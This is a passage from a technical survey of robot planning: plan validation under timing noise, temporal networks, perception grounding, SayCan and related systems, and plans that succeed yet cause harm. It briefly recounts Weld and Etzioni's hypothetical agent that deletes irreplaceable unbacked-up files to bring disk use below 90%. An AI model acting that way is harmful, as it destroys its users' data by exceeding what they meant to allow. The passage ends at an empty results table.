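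Another difficulty is deciding when to test the goal. A plan might end with enough water in the sink but the tap still running. VAL tests the goal after the last event that follows the last action, so it would detect that the sink later overflows. Howey and colleagues note that one could instead argue that a plan has usefully achieved its goal if the event that spoils it comes long afterwards.

Small numerical errors can change the result too. If the predicted water level peaks exactly at the rim, a rounding error determines whether the model has a flood. A model of a bouncing ball can have infinitely many bounces in a finite time, each shorter than the last, and VAL would then fail unpredictably or never finish. Its designers advise modellers to avoid such cases.

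### Events that might happen at any time

Unlike the overflow, which follows from the water level, a child wandering into the kitchen and taking the cup is unpredictable. *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) studies events that may or may not occur while a plan runs. Such events can disrupt the plan, put the goal out of reach or damage the robot.

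*On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature*, a later paper, treats nature as a possible adversary that chooses which events happen and when. The paper defines a robust plan as a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal whatever nature chooses. If the child can take the cup from the table at any moment, no robust plan exists for putting it there, even though the ordinary plan would work on most evenings. This standard makes sense when a badly timed event could wreck the robot, but it is too strict for many household tasks. A robust plan also protects only against events that the modeller has listed.

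### Shifting the times at random

Even without outside events, no robot acts at exactly the planned moment. In a paper for their 2005 workshop, Fox and colleagues therefore extended VAL to test whether a plan stays valid when its timing is slightly off. The authors, Fox, Howey and Long, distinguish soundness from robustness. A plan is sound if it is valid against the domain model, with every action exactly on time. It is robust if it also holds up against an execution model, which describes how accurately the machine can follow the plan. (Nguyen and colleagues' robustness concerned doubtful parts of the action model instead.)

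Two plans for the sink both turn the tap on at 0 seconds, but one turns it off at 80 seconds and the other at 87.5. Both are sound, because the tap may run for anything from 75 seconds to just under 100. If each action can be early or late by up to δ seconds, the running time can change by up to 2δ. The first plan is therefore safe only if δ is at most 2.5 seconds, and the second only if δ is below 6.25 seconds.

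PDDL2.1 has a simpler safeguard. It requires a minimum gap between actions that could interfere with each other. This keeps those actions in order but doesn't protect the sink, where the order is already certain and only the duration matters.

For larger plans, Fox and colleagues use VAL to test randomly altered copies of the plan, 1,000 by default. In each copy, VAL shifts every action's time by a random amount within a chosen bound, then checks the result in the usual way. It reports the share of copies that were valid and where the others failed. VAL can also vary the lengths of actions and slightly disturb continuously changing quantities, such as a water level, when an action's conditions refer to them. It does not vary the timing of events, because the researchers assume that the world reacts without delay. That assumption is reasonable for an overflowing sink but not for events that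 represent other people's reactions, which they left for later work.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a plan's true chance of staying valid is 99% or less. The probability that *N* independent trials all succeed is then at most 0.99ᴺ. To be 99% confident that the true chance is higher, one needs this probability to be below 1%:

0.99ᴺ < 0.01, so N > ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2

So 459 successes without a failure are enough. The table gives the number needed for other standards. Fox and colleagues calculated the first two rows, and the third follows from the same formula.

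| Chance of success to establish | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 59 | 90 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 459 |
| Above 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The paper also states that 1,000 successes give 99% confidence in a success rate of at least 99.77%. The same formula gives 99.54% for 99% confidence, and 99.77% corresponds to 90% confidence.

The number of trials needed does not depend on the length of the plan or the size of the model, so the method is practical for plans too complicated to analyse exactly. It is less useful where failures must be very rare. A robot that fills the sink ten times a day and fails 1% of the time will fail once every ten days on average.

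The confidence also applies only to the kinds of disturbance that the trials include. If the trials shift action times by up to two seconds, even 46,050 successes provide no evidence about a one-minute delay or a blocked drain. The random shifts are also independent, so a late action is as likely to be followed by an early one as by another late one. A robot with a low battery, however, may be late for every action, and by more each time.

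### What the random trials found

Fox and colleagues tested a plan with nine actions, one at each peak and trough of a thermostat-controlled temperature. The plan was valid as written. When they shifted the actions by up to 4 time units, it stayed valid in 122 of 1,000 trials.

In this example, they could calculate the exact tolerance, which is √10, or about 3.16 time units. If the shifts are spread evenly between −4 and 4, each action falls within the tolerance with probability 3.16/4, or about 79%. All nine do so with probability

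0.79⁹ ≈ 0.12

which agrees with the trials. VAL's own search for the tolerance gave 3.159, with a margin of 0.005.

Failure counts can make later actions look more reliable than they are. In an earlier run of 100 trials, the first action failed 22 times and the last only twice, although every action was equally fragile. Each trial stopped at the first failure, so few trials reached the last action. An engineer who repaired only the action with the most recorded failures would then see the next action fail almost as often as the first had.

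Another plan, from the 2002 planning competition, involved passengers boarding and leaving an aircraft. The planner had left gaps of 0.001 time units between some actions, the minimum the rules allowed. The plan stayed valid in 43.1% of 1,000 trials that shifted both the times and the lengths of actions by up to 0.001. In 157 of the failures, the plane took off before the first passenger had finished boarding.

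The result shows that packing actions as tightly as the rules allow can produce a valid plan that no real airline could follow. The plan could still have been useful, since slightly longer gaps would probably have prevented most of the failures.

VAL estimated this plan's tolerance at about 0.00046, yet 14 of 1,000 trials failed with shifts of only 0.0004. The search can miss rare failures because it accepts a shift after 59 successes. The gap of 0.001 between the first boarding and take-off is certain to be enough only if the shift is at most a third of that, about 0.00033, because the end of boarding can move by twice the shift and the take-off by the shift itself.

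### Plans that start from slightly wrong numbers

*An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues, 2025) varies the numbers in the starting state instead of the action times. In its simplest example, a car has to stop between 99 and 101 units along a road. The paper compares two valid plans, one slow and one fast, when the car's drag and acceleration differ slightly from the modelled values. The table gives 95% intervals for each plan's chance of success, from 1,000 trials per setting.

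| Largest error in drag and acceleration | Slow plan (25 time units) | Fast plan (17 time units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99–100% | 54–60% |
| 5% | 18–22% | 9–12% |
| 10% | 8–12% | 4–7% |

The slow plan avoids the speeds at which drag begins to matter, so an error in the drag figure affects it less. In every failure, the car could accelerate and brake as planned, but it stopped in the wrong place or was still moving. The plan was therefore executable but not valid.

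The researchers also measured how far a plan misses its goal, because a near miss is often good enough. They tested ten plans for traffic lights on a main road in Yorkshire against 90 scenarios from real weekday mornings. For a plan to succeed 90% of the time, the traffic targets usually needed a tolerance of about 5% on the most probable estimate and about 20% on a cautious one. Using past traffic is clearly better than inventing error bounds, provided future mornings resemble the recorded ones, which all came from three weeks in 2022.

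### Deciding when to act as the plan runs

A fixed timetable is a poor choice when some durations vary a lot. A robot that has to remove a pan after the water boils should wait for the water to boil, not act at a time chosen an hour earlier. A simple temporal network with uncertainty, or STNU, represents such problems. It consists of:

- events, such as the start or end of an action;
- limits on the time between pairs of events, such as "at most 10 minutes after arrival";
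- uncertain durations, each with a minimum and a maximum, whose actual length the executive (the program that runs the plan) learns only when they end.

The network is dynamically controllable if the executive has a strategy that meets every limit, whatever values the uncertain durations take within their bounds. The strategy can depend on what has already happened but not on durations that are still unknown.

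*Agile Controllability of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty and Oracles* (Eder, Posenato and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three events, A, X and C. A production and delivery job starts at A and ends at C, 10 to 20 minutes later (taking the time units as minutes). A parking permit must be issued at X, 3 to 4 minutes before C.

Since X comes before C, the executive must schedule X without knowing when C will occur. X must happen at most 7 minutes after A if the job takes 10 minutes, but at least 16 minutes after A if it takes 20. No time satisfies both limits, and waiting for C would be too late, so the network is not dynamically controllable.

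Changing when the permit is due, or what the executive learns in advance, can solve the problem:

| When the permit is due | Does the executive have a safe strategy? |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 minutes before the delivery | No. |
| 2 to 20 minutes before the delivery | Yes. Issue it 2 minutes after the job starts. |
| 3 to 4 minutes after the delivery | Yes. Wait for the delivery, then issue it 3 minutes later. |
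| 3 to 4 minutes before the delivery, and the driver reports the exact arrival time at least 3 minutes ahead | Yes. Issue it 3 minutes before the reported time. |

In the first row, the permit window is one minute wide, but the delivery time varies by ten minutes. In the second, the window is 18 minutes wide, so one fixed time works for every possible delivery. A network with such a fixed timetable is strongly controllable. The first network is only weakly controllable, meaning a suitable timetable exists for each possible duration, but the executive would have to know the duration in advance.

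*Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025) gives a longer example. A technician drives to a client for 20 to 40 minutes and must start the repair, which takes 30 to 90 minutes, within 10 minutes of arriving. The repair must fit between 10:00 and 12:00, and the technician must finish within 135 minutes of setting off. One safe strategy is to leave at 9:30 and start the repair 10 minutes after arriving if the drive took less than 35 minutes, or 5 minutes after if it took longer or exactly 35. In the worst case, a 40-minute drive, a 5-minute wait and a 90-minute repair total exactly 135 minutes.

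A checking algorithm treats the limits as a graph and derives new limits from the old ones, so it doesn't have to try every combination of durations. In the parking example, X had to be both at most 7 and at least 16 minutes after A. If the limits contradict each other in this way, no safe strategy exists.

The algorithm with the best known worst-case cost comes from Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi (2018), in *Faster Dynamic Controllability Checking for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*. Its running time grows in proportion to

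mn + k²n + kn log n

for n events, m limits and k uncertain durations. Earlier algorithms took time proportional to n⁵, then n⁴, then n³. A later version has the same worst-case cost but runs about ten times faster in practice, and its designers, Hunsberger and Posenato, in *Speeding up the RUL¯ Dynamic-Controllability-Checking Algorithm for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, report that nobody expects a better worst-case bound.

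These checks take only modest computation, but their notation can't express alternatives ("before lunch or after 3 p.m.") or limits that apply only under some conditions. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) proves that allowing either makes the problem PSPACE-complete, as hard as finding a classical plan.

### Guarantees and probabilities

Dynamic controllability guarantees success in every case within the bounds, but it doesn't distinguish a plan that would fail once in a thousand runs from one that would always fail. In *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, Brooks, Reed and colleagues (2015) estimate how likely a plan is to meet its time limits. They give each uncertain duration a probability distribution, simulate the plan many times, and count the successes.

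The researchers tested this on small wheeled robots that had to cross a junction without colliding. They first timed the robots' movements, then ran each plan 50 times on the real robots for each of several deadlines. The predicted success rates followed the real ones much more closely than the usual measure, total slack in the schedule, did. Total slack can mislead because it doesn't account for when the slack occurs. A two-second window from 5.5 to 7.5 seconds covered 91.7% of the robots' forward moves, while a four-second window from 7.5 to 11.5 seconds covered only 6%.

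The real robots succeeded more often than the simulations predicted. Brooks and colleagues think this was because the simulations treated each movement's duration as independent of the others, when a robot that ran fast on one stretch tended to run fast on the next. In other settings, the same assumption could make predictions too optimistic.

Brooks and colleagues present their measure as a supplement to controllability, which seems right. A guarantee is worth having when a missed deadline could injure someone, even if it requires longer gaps or an earlier start, but a plan with a 95% chance of success is usually good enough when the worst outcome is that a cup of tea goes cold.

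The guarantee still holds only when durations stay within their assumed bounds. If the technician's drive takes 50 minutes and the repair takes 90, the job overruns under any strategy. Wider bounds cover more cases but may leave no safe strategy. How often durations stay within their bounds gives a rough probability of success. If a dynamically controllable plan has 20 uncertain durations, each within its bounds 99% of the time, the chance that at least one falls outside is at most 20 × 1%, or 20%. The plan therefore meets its limits at least 80% of the time, even if the delays are related. With 100 such durations, this lower bound drops to zero.

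## From symbols to perception and physical movement

Even when a plan contains the right actions at the right times, a robot still has to connect the plan's symbols to its sensors and motors, which researchers call grounding. For the cup plan, the robot has to decide from its camera images whether "cup in cupboard" is true, and turn "take the cup" into arm movements. VAL does not check grounding, because it receives the facts as a finished list and the actions as names.

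In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, Quartey (2026) treats a grounded fact as a yes-or-no function of the physical state, ξ. This state includes everything physical about the robot and the kitchen, down to the angle of each joint and the position of each cup. The symbolic state lists the facts that are true of ξ. No robot observes ξ completely, so it has to estimate from its sensors whether each fact is true.

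Recognising objects is not enough to establish some facts. For example, whether a cup is "left of the teapot" depends on where the observer stands. LIMP, an instruction-following system in the dissertation, judges such relations from the origin of the robot's map and treats each object as a single point. This is enough for many instructions, but the robot cannot tell from one point whether a cup is inside the cupboard or sticking out of it. Quartey notes that checking containment may require information about shape, contact or volume.

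### One symbolic state, many kitchens

After the robot opens the cupboard, the cup plan's modelled state has three facts: the cupboard is open, the cup is in it, and the hand is empty. Many different kitchens fit that description.

| Where the cup is | "Take the cup" in the model | "Take the cup" with a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| At the front of the shelf | Allowed | The gripper closes around it. |
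| Behind a large teapot | Allowed | The gripper cannot get past the teapot. |
| At the back of the top shelf | Allowed | The arm is too short. |
| Jammed inside a bowl | Allowed | The fingers find nothing to hold. |

Symbolic planning is manageable because it leaves out positions. A planner that distinguished every position of the cup would have infinitely many states to consider. Without positions, the planner can still decide that the cupboard must be open before the robot takes the cup, but the robot needs them to move its arm.

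A modeller could add the precondition "cup reachable", but a program would still have to calculate whether it is true in each scene. The answer depends on the arm, the robot's position and every object nearby, and it can change whenever the robot moves something. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning and control, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it, and that one arm may not be able to reach a place that another can.

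### Task and motion planning

The program that does this is a motion planner. It describes the robot by a configuration *q*, a list of its joint angles and the position of its base. Let C_free be the set of configurations in which the robot touches nothing it shouldn't. A movement is then a path

γ: [0, 1] → C_free

that starts at the robot's present configuration, γ(0), and ends at one from which it can grasp the cup, γ(1). Every point in between must also be in C_free. Once the robot holds the cup, the cup becomes part of the moving arm, so C_free changes and the next movement needs a new calculation.

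The simplest way to combine symbolic planning with motion planning is to find a symbolic plan first and then find a movement for each action. If the problem has the downward refinement property, this always works and the planner never has to reconsider its symbolic plan. The property means that every symbolic plan that solves the problem can be turned into movements.

The property can fail even in an ordinary cupboard. Suppose the shelf is 30 cm wide and has 25 cm of space above it, and a teapot 20 cm wide and 20 cm tall stands in front of the cup. This leaves at most 10 cm beside the teapot and 5 cm above it, but the gripper is 12 cm thick in every direction. The plan "open the cupboard, take the cup, put it on the table" is valid in the model, but the robot can't take the cup without a collision. A longer plan, in which the robot first moves the teapot to the counter, would work. A planner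 that looks for the shortest symbolic plan won't find it, because the action model doesn't include the fact that the teapot blocks the cup.

Task and motion planning searches for the actions and the movements together. Systems differ in the details, but a typical search goes like this:

1. Find a symbolic plan.
2. For each action, propose a place to stand, a grip and a path.
3. Test whether the arm can reach and whether anything collides.
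4. If a test fails, try other choices, including different choices for earlier actions.
5. If none works, look for another symbolic plan, for example one that moves the object in the way.

Step 4 includes earlier actions because a choice can cause trouble long after the robot makes it. The cup may be easiest to pick up from above, but if the robot then has to slide it onto a low shelf, its hand will hit the shelf above. The robot should have gripped the cup from the side. Quartey describes PDDLStream, a planning system that handles such cases by linking symbolic search to procedures that generate and test grips, positions and movements.

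This check is much stronger than VAL's and would catch the teapot before the robot moved, but it can still reject a workable plan or accept one that will fail. Many motion planners try configurations at random, so running out of time does not prove that no path exists, and the robot may give up on a plan that would have worked. A path that passes is collision-free only in the robot's map of the kitchen, which may lack a glass the depth camera missed. As Gao and colleagues observe, an image can show an object's shape while leaving its weight and friction uncertain. The arm may therefore follow its path perfectly and still drop a wet cup.

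### When the starting facts come from a camera

In many recent systems, a vision-language model supplies the facts. The system shows the model an image, asks a question about each fact, such as "Is the cupboard open?", and passes the answers to a planner as the initial state. A validator that checks the plan against the same answers cannot detect when one of them is wrong.

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) gives an example from a simulated home, where a robot has to put a book on a shelf. A radio appears behind the robot's gripper in the image, and the vision-language model wrongly classifies the robot as holding the book. The resulting plan is to go to the shelf and put the book down. This plan is valid from the assumed starting state, but the robot arrives at the shelf without the book.

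A model that judges individual facts accurately can still get the whole state wrong, because small errors add up across facts as they do across the steps of a long plan. If the model judges each of 50 facts correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole state right only about 36% of the time. Some of the errors will involve facts the plan never uses. Even so, *SkillWrapper* (2025), which tested a vision-language model on two robots, reports that the model's accuracy on individual predicates was generally much higher than the rate of successful planning, partly because a single misjudged fact could make planning fail.

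It is therefore more useful to measure the effect on finished plans than the accuracy of each fact. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge the facts in two test domains and planned from its single most likely state. The plans reached the goal in 70.7% of problems about rearranging groceries on tables, compared with 95.0% for an oracle. With realistic images of stacked blocks, the rate was 16.7%. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, but the gap between the two domains suggests that a success rate from one kind of scene does not reliably predict the rate in another.

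### Planning for more than one possible scene

A vision-language model's answer also comes with probabilities, which most systems discard. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" a probability of 0.36, the estimated probability that the fact is true is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Azran and Keren use these estimates to build a small belief state.

In their example, a robot is putting away groceries. The model is 60% confident that the top shelf is clear and 95% confident that the bottom shelf is. If the two judgements are independent, there are four possible states:

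| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both shelves clear | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Only the bottom shelf clear | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 |
| Only the top shelf clear | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Neither shelf clear | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

A planner that keeps only the most likely state treats both shelves as clear and may put the milk on the top one, where it has a 40% chance of hitting something. The researchers' method adds states from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then looks for one plan that works in all of them. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps the top two rows, which total 0.95. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so the milk goes there. The method also discards impossible states, such as those with the milk in two places at once.

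A version that searches for the highest threshold at which a plan still exists raised the success rate from 70.7% to 80.0% on the groceries and from 16.7% to 32.6% on the blocks, where about two-thirds of plans still failed.

Azran and colleagues prove that the true state must be in the set if the total error δ is smaller than the threshold θ. δ is the sum, over all the facts, of the distance between each estimated probability and the truth (1 for a true fact, 0 for a false one). The true state has a probability of at least 1 − δ, so all the other states together have a probability of at most δ. Since δ is below θ, no set can reach θ without including the true state. The condition is hard to meet because the errors add up across facts. With 50 facts and a threshold of 0.9, the average error has to be below 0.018 per fact.

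Their own system, RoVLaP, also updates its probabilities with every new image. The table compares its results on simulated household tasks with those of a system that keeps only the most likely state. Both used GPT-4.1.

| Tasks | First plan valid: one state (%) | First plan valid: RoVLaP (%) | Task completed: one state (%) | Task completed: RoVLaP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 86.7 |
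| Medium | 50.0 | 50.0 | 21.4 | 57.1 |
| Hard | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 66.7 |

On the medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plans were valid no more often than the competing system's, so its advantage must have come from what it did after the first plan. In one task, where a bowl was inside a closed cabinet, a system that represents only a single state can keep planning to walk to the bowl even though it cannot see it. RoVLaP assigns some probability to the bowl being hidden and opens the cabinet. Judging by the percentages, each row probably covers only about 9 to 15 trials, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

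The updating rule multiplies the odds from each image as if the images were independent evidence, so it can compound a repeated error. Suppose a reflection makes an empty gripper look full, and the model gives a 60% probability that the robot is holding something. Ten images with the same reflection raise that to 1.5¹⁰ / (1 + 1.5¹⁰), or about 98%. The researchers' proof that the estimates eventually become good enough doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the model always gives the right answer about whatever is visible a higher probability than the wrong one.

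### How executability became a measure

Interest in whether language models' plans could run at all grew in 2022, before most systems looked at a scene. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked language models for plans for 88 everyday tasks, such as "make breakfast", and tested them in the simulated homes of VirtualHome. They used two measures:

- **Executability:** the simulator can parse every step, and no step breaks its rules, such as taking milk from a closed fridge.
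- **Correctness:** people who read the plan agree that it would complete the task.

As in PDDL, an executable plan may not achieve its goal. Here a plan can also be correct without being executable. For example, instructions that one person writes for another usually make sense, but a simulator can't run them.

GPT-3's plans read well but rarely ran in the simulator, so the researchers added a second language model to translate them. It replaced each step with whichever of the simulator's 47,522 permitted steps was closest in meaning. GPT-3 then wrote its next step with the replacement in its prompt.

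| Who wrote the plans | Executable (%) | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 78 |
| GPT-3 with translation | 73 | 66 |
| Codex with translation | 79 | 55 |
| People, using VirtualHome's own steps | 100 | 70 |

Translation made GPT-3's plans about nine times as likely to run but somewhat less likely to be correct. Some steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", had no single equivalent, and some plans stopped early because the simulator lacked a necessary action or object. These gaps also help explain why plans written by people scored only 70%. GPT-2's executability was higher mostly because it often copied the example plan from its prompt, which ran but was for a different task.

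The correctness scores are also flawed, because judges could accept an incomplete plan by filling in the missing steps themselves. For "go to sleep", for example, smaller models sometimes produced only "go to bed". Huang and colleagues also assumed that some other program could carry out a step like "grab cup". Their executability measure is similar to a plan validator's check, with an added test of wording, and doesn't involve a physical arm.

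Other researchers soon adopted both measures. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) gave the model information about the simulated home and reported improvements of 310% in executability and 147% in correctness over an earlier method. It judged correctness automatically from the final state of the home. *PlaSma* (2023) kept the human judges and used the measures to compare a smaller model with GPT-3.

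### SayCan

A few months after the VirtualHome study, a team at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots tried to connect a language model to what a real robot could do at that moment. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe the system, SayCan. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". For each skill, SayCan multiplies two numbers:

score = (probability that the skill is a sensible next step) × (probability that it will succeed from here)

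The language model provides the left-hand number from the instruction and the steps so far. A separate network, trained on successful and failed attempts, estimates the right-hand number from the robot's camera image. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, then repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

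| Skill | Sensible next step | Will succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Go to the table | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The language model's score alone would rank picking up a sponge first, even when no sponge is there. Multiplying that score by each skill's chance of success ranks finding a sponge first instead. Once a sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises, and that skill can rank first.

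Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, first in a copy of an office kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and then in the real kitchen. Human judges decided separately whether the chosen skills were right and whether the robot completed the task. The last row gives results from a smaller test of 21 requests that involved drawers.

| Setting | Right skills chosen (%) | Task completed (%) |
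|---|---|---|
| Copy of the kitchen | 84 | 74 |
| Real kitchen | 81 | 60 |
| Drawer tasks | 100 | 33 |

Without the estimates of success, the system chose the right skills only 67% of the time. The estimates helped most when an instruction began partway through a task, such as with the object already in the robot's hand, raising the rate from 18% to 64%.

The drawer tasks show most clearly that a correct plan does not guarantee success. Every plan was correct, but two-thirds of the attempts failed because the robot could not reliably perform the movements in sequence. The move to the real kitchen had a similar but smaller effect. Planning was only slightly worse, but the completion rate fell by 14 percentage points.

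SayCan's rule has limits that better estimates would not remove. It scores only the next skill, so it can choose a step that succeeds now but makes a later one impossible, a problem that task and motion planning tries to avoid. For skills that the robot learned by imitation, the estimate also came from a separately trained network, so it described how well a different controller would do. Current language models plan far better than the one SayCan used, but a better model would not have helped with the drawers.

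### Newer systems

LIMP uses more of the instruction in the geometric search. A language model translates the instruction into temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "first", "until" and "never". The system then finds the objects the instruction mentions in images from an earlier tour of the building, and the motion planner treats anything the user wants to avoid as an obstacle. The user can inspect the translated instruction and the chosen objects before the robot moves.

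Quartey compares LIMP with a planner based on SayCan's approach, both using GPT-4, on 150 instructions in five real environments. On instructions that combined spatial descriptions with rules about order or avoidance, 79% of LIMP's plans met every requirement, compared with 38% of the other planner's. Both scored 100% on simply worded requests. When the user only hinted at what they wanted, for instance by mentioning that they like fruit, LIMP scored 76% and the other planner 96%. These figures count correct plans, not completed tasks, so they correspond to the middle column of the SayCan table.

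LIMP also relies on the map staying accurate, but the map becomes outdated as soon as the robot moves something. In another of the dissertation's experiments, a simulated robot carries a ball from under a garden table to a spot beside a conifer, then receives another instruction involving the same ball. With the original map, the robot would search under the table, about 3.7 metres from where it had left the ball. A system called REALM updates the map with the position that the plan predicts. In the test, this position was within 2 cm of where REALM then detected the ball. The test used simulated movements and computer-generated images of the result, so it did not cover the robot dropping the ball on the way.

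PACTS, also from the dissertation, trains each skill to predict the facts that its movements will produce. On two simulated kitchen tasks, its predictions were between 82% and 91% accurate, depending on the type of network. Although PACTS had learned from labelled demonstrations of those tasks, it beat a separate predictor in only two of the four versions tested. In a simpler block-pushing task, the best version reached 94%. A planner can use such predictions to choose the next skill, but not to confirm that a movement worked, because they are made before the movement.

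Gao and colleagues point out that closing the gripper does not confirm a secure hold. A robot can recognise the right cup, reach it without a collision, and then close its gripper on air or on a handle that is about to slip.

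## Plans that run to the end and still fail or do harm

If the gripper misses the cup, the plan fails at the cupboard, and a camera can show that the cup is still on the shelf. Other mistakes don't stop the robot from finishing the plan. If the robot has just cut up raw chicken and doesn't wash its gripper, it can still open the cupboard, take the cup and put it on the table, but the owner then drinks from a cup with chicken juice on it.

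This is a latent failure, which blocks no action when it happens but spoils the result or causes harm later. An immediate failure, such as a locked cupboard door, blocks an action and so reveals that something is wrong. Some failures are also irreversible, meaning that no later action can correct them. The robot could wash the dirty cup before anybody uses it, but washing does not help once the owner has drunk from it. Irreversible failures can also be obvious, as when the robot smashes a cup.

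### Indirect effects

The plan passes a validator's check for two separate reasons. The action model leaves out the effect of a dirty gripper on the cup, and the goal does not require a clean cup. Correcting only one of these would still let the plan pass.

| Does "take" make the cup dirty in the model? | Does the goal require a clean cup? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The plan passes. |
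| No | Yes | The plan passes, because the cup starts clean and no listed effect changes that. |
| Yes | No | The plan passes, because the goal does not mention dirt. |
| Yes | Yes | The plan fails. |

A modeller can correct the "take" action by adding a conditional effect:

```
(when (hand-dirty) (not (clean ?x)))
```

But the robot also touched the cupboard handle, so the next person to open the cupboard will get chicken juice on their hand. The "open" action therefore needs a similar line, and so does every other action that involves contact. Researchers call the difficulty of accounting for such indirect effects the ramification problem. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) illustrates it with a light switch. Flipping the switch directly changes only its position, but the light may go out, somebody may trip over a chair in the dark, the chair may fall into a television, and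 the television may implode and set off the fire alarm.

Writing every consequence into every action soon becomes unmanageable. In Thielscher's simple notation, each rule covers one combination of circumstances. If a switch belongs to *n* circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb, describing a flip takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits. PDDL's conditional effects need only a couple of lines per bulb, but a modeller who adds a bulb still has to revise every action that can move the switch.

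The alternative is to write each general law once and have a program work out the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a suitcase with two locks. If the left lock is already open, opening the right one also opens the suitcase, so the law about locks has to override the usual assumption that facts not mentioned in an action's description stay the same.

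A law of this kind does not determine which fact should change. Thielscher describes a circuit in which the light is on exactly when both switches are closed. If switch 2 is closed and somebody closes switch 1, the law holds again if the light comes on, but it also holds if the light stays off and switch 2 springs open. Thielscher therefore adds a causal rule that closing switch 1 causes the light to come on, provided switch 2 is closed. A program first applies an action's direct effects, then applies such rules one at a time until the state satisfies every law. Once somebody has written a rule that dirty things make clean things dirty on contact, the program can use the same procedure to infer that the chicken juice on the gripper has made the cup dirty.

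### Goals that leave things out

Even when a planning model lists every effect of an action, a plan can do harm if its goal does not rule out the harmful effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but its goal did not explicitly prescribe. Most side effects are harmless, and people rarely list the harmful ones because they expect common sense to rule them out.

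Klassen and her co-authors argue that this problem was less visible when one person wrote both the model and the goal, because the goal tended to cover everything in the model. If a program learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may not know which facts the model contains. The researchers also point out that the standard planning competitions treat the written goal as a complete statement of what people want. A planner's success there therefore doesn't show how it affects things the goal leaves out.

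The problem is much older than language models. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They propose two kinds of standing instruction:

- **Dont-disturb:** no action may make a given condition false if it was true at the start. This takes priority over the goal, so the agent refuses the task if there is no other way to do it.
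- **Restore:** the agent may break the condition during the plan but should re-establish it by the end. The goal takes priority over this one.

If a dont-disturb instruction protects files that have no backup, the agent can copy a file to tape before deleting it, find another way to save space, or refuse. The original cup plan left the cupboard door open, and a restore instruction about cupboard doors would add a fourth action to close it. A restore instruction about clean cups would have the robot wash the cup, provided the model includes the dirt. Weld and Etzioni avoid the ramification problem by requiring modellers to list every effect of every action.

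The owner writes standing instructions once for all tasks, but still has to think of them. Klassen and colleagues describe a planner that needs no such list because it minimises the number of facts the plan changes. However, it treats all changes alike, so a smashed vase and a moved chair each count as one. Another version counts how many goals the plan puts out of reach for others. In their example, a leaking truck can drive straight to a factory, but its trail of oil then blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. Counting blocked goals comes closer to measuring harm, but somebody has to specify what goals others might have.

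### Latent failures in a modelled kitchen

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, measured how often language models write plans with latent failures. They built a symbolic model of a kitchen from online recipes, with 77 actions and 262 objects. Each object has fixed properties, such as "protein", and states that can change, such as "raw" or "dirty". For each of 100 cooking tasks, a language model received the goal and the full description of the kitchen and wrote a complete plan. A program then checked the plan in two stages:

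1. It went through the actions in order, recorded every false precondition as an immediate failure, and updated the state. It also tracked contamination, which spreads from raw meat or unwashed vegetables to a surface, and from the surface to other food.
2. After the last action, it searched the final state for food that was contaminated, raw or unwashed, and for appliances that were still on.

The researchers' main example is a meal of chicken and salad.

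| Action | Preconditions | Contaminated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slice raw chicken on the cutting board | All true | Chicken and board |
| Cook the chicken | All true | Board |
| Slice the salad vegetables on the same board | All true | Board and vegetables |
| Serve the meal | All true | Board and vegetables |

The plan passes a check of preconditions but fails the audit because the vegetables are still contaminated when the robot serves them. Lu and her co-authors class this failure as irreversible, since no later action makes the salad safe. Whether a failure like this is irreversible depends on the recipe and the ingredients available. Cooking would have made the vegetables safe for a soup, and a robot with more lettuce could wash the board and start the salad again.

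The table gives the results for plans that each model wrote in one attempt, out of 100. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | No errors | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Latent failure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
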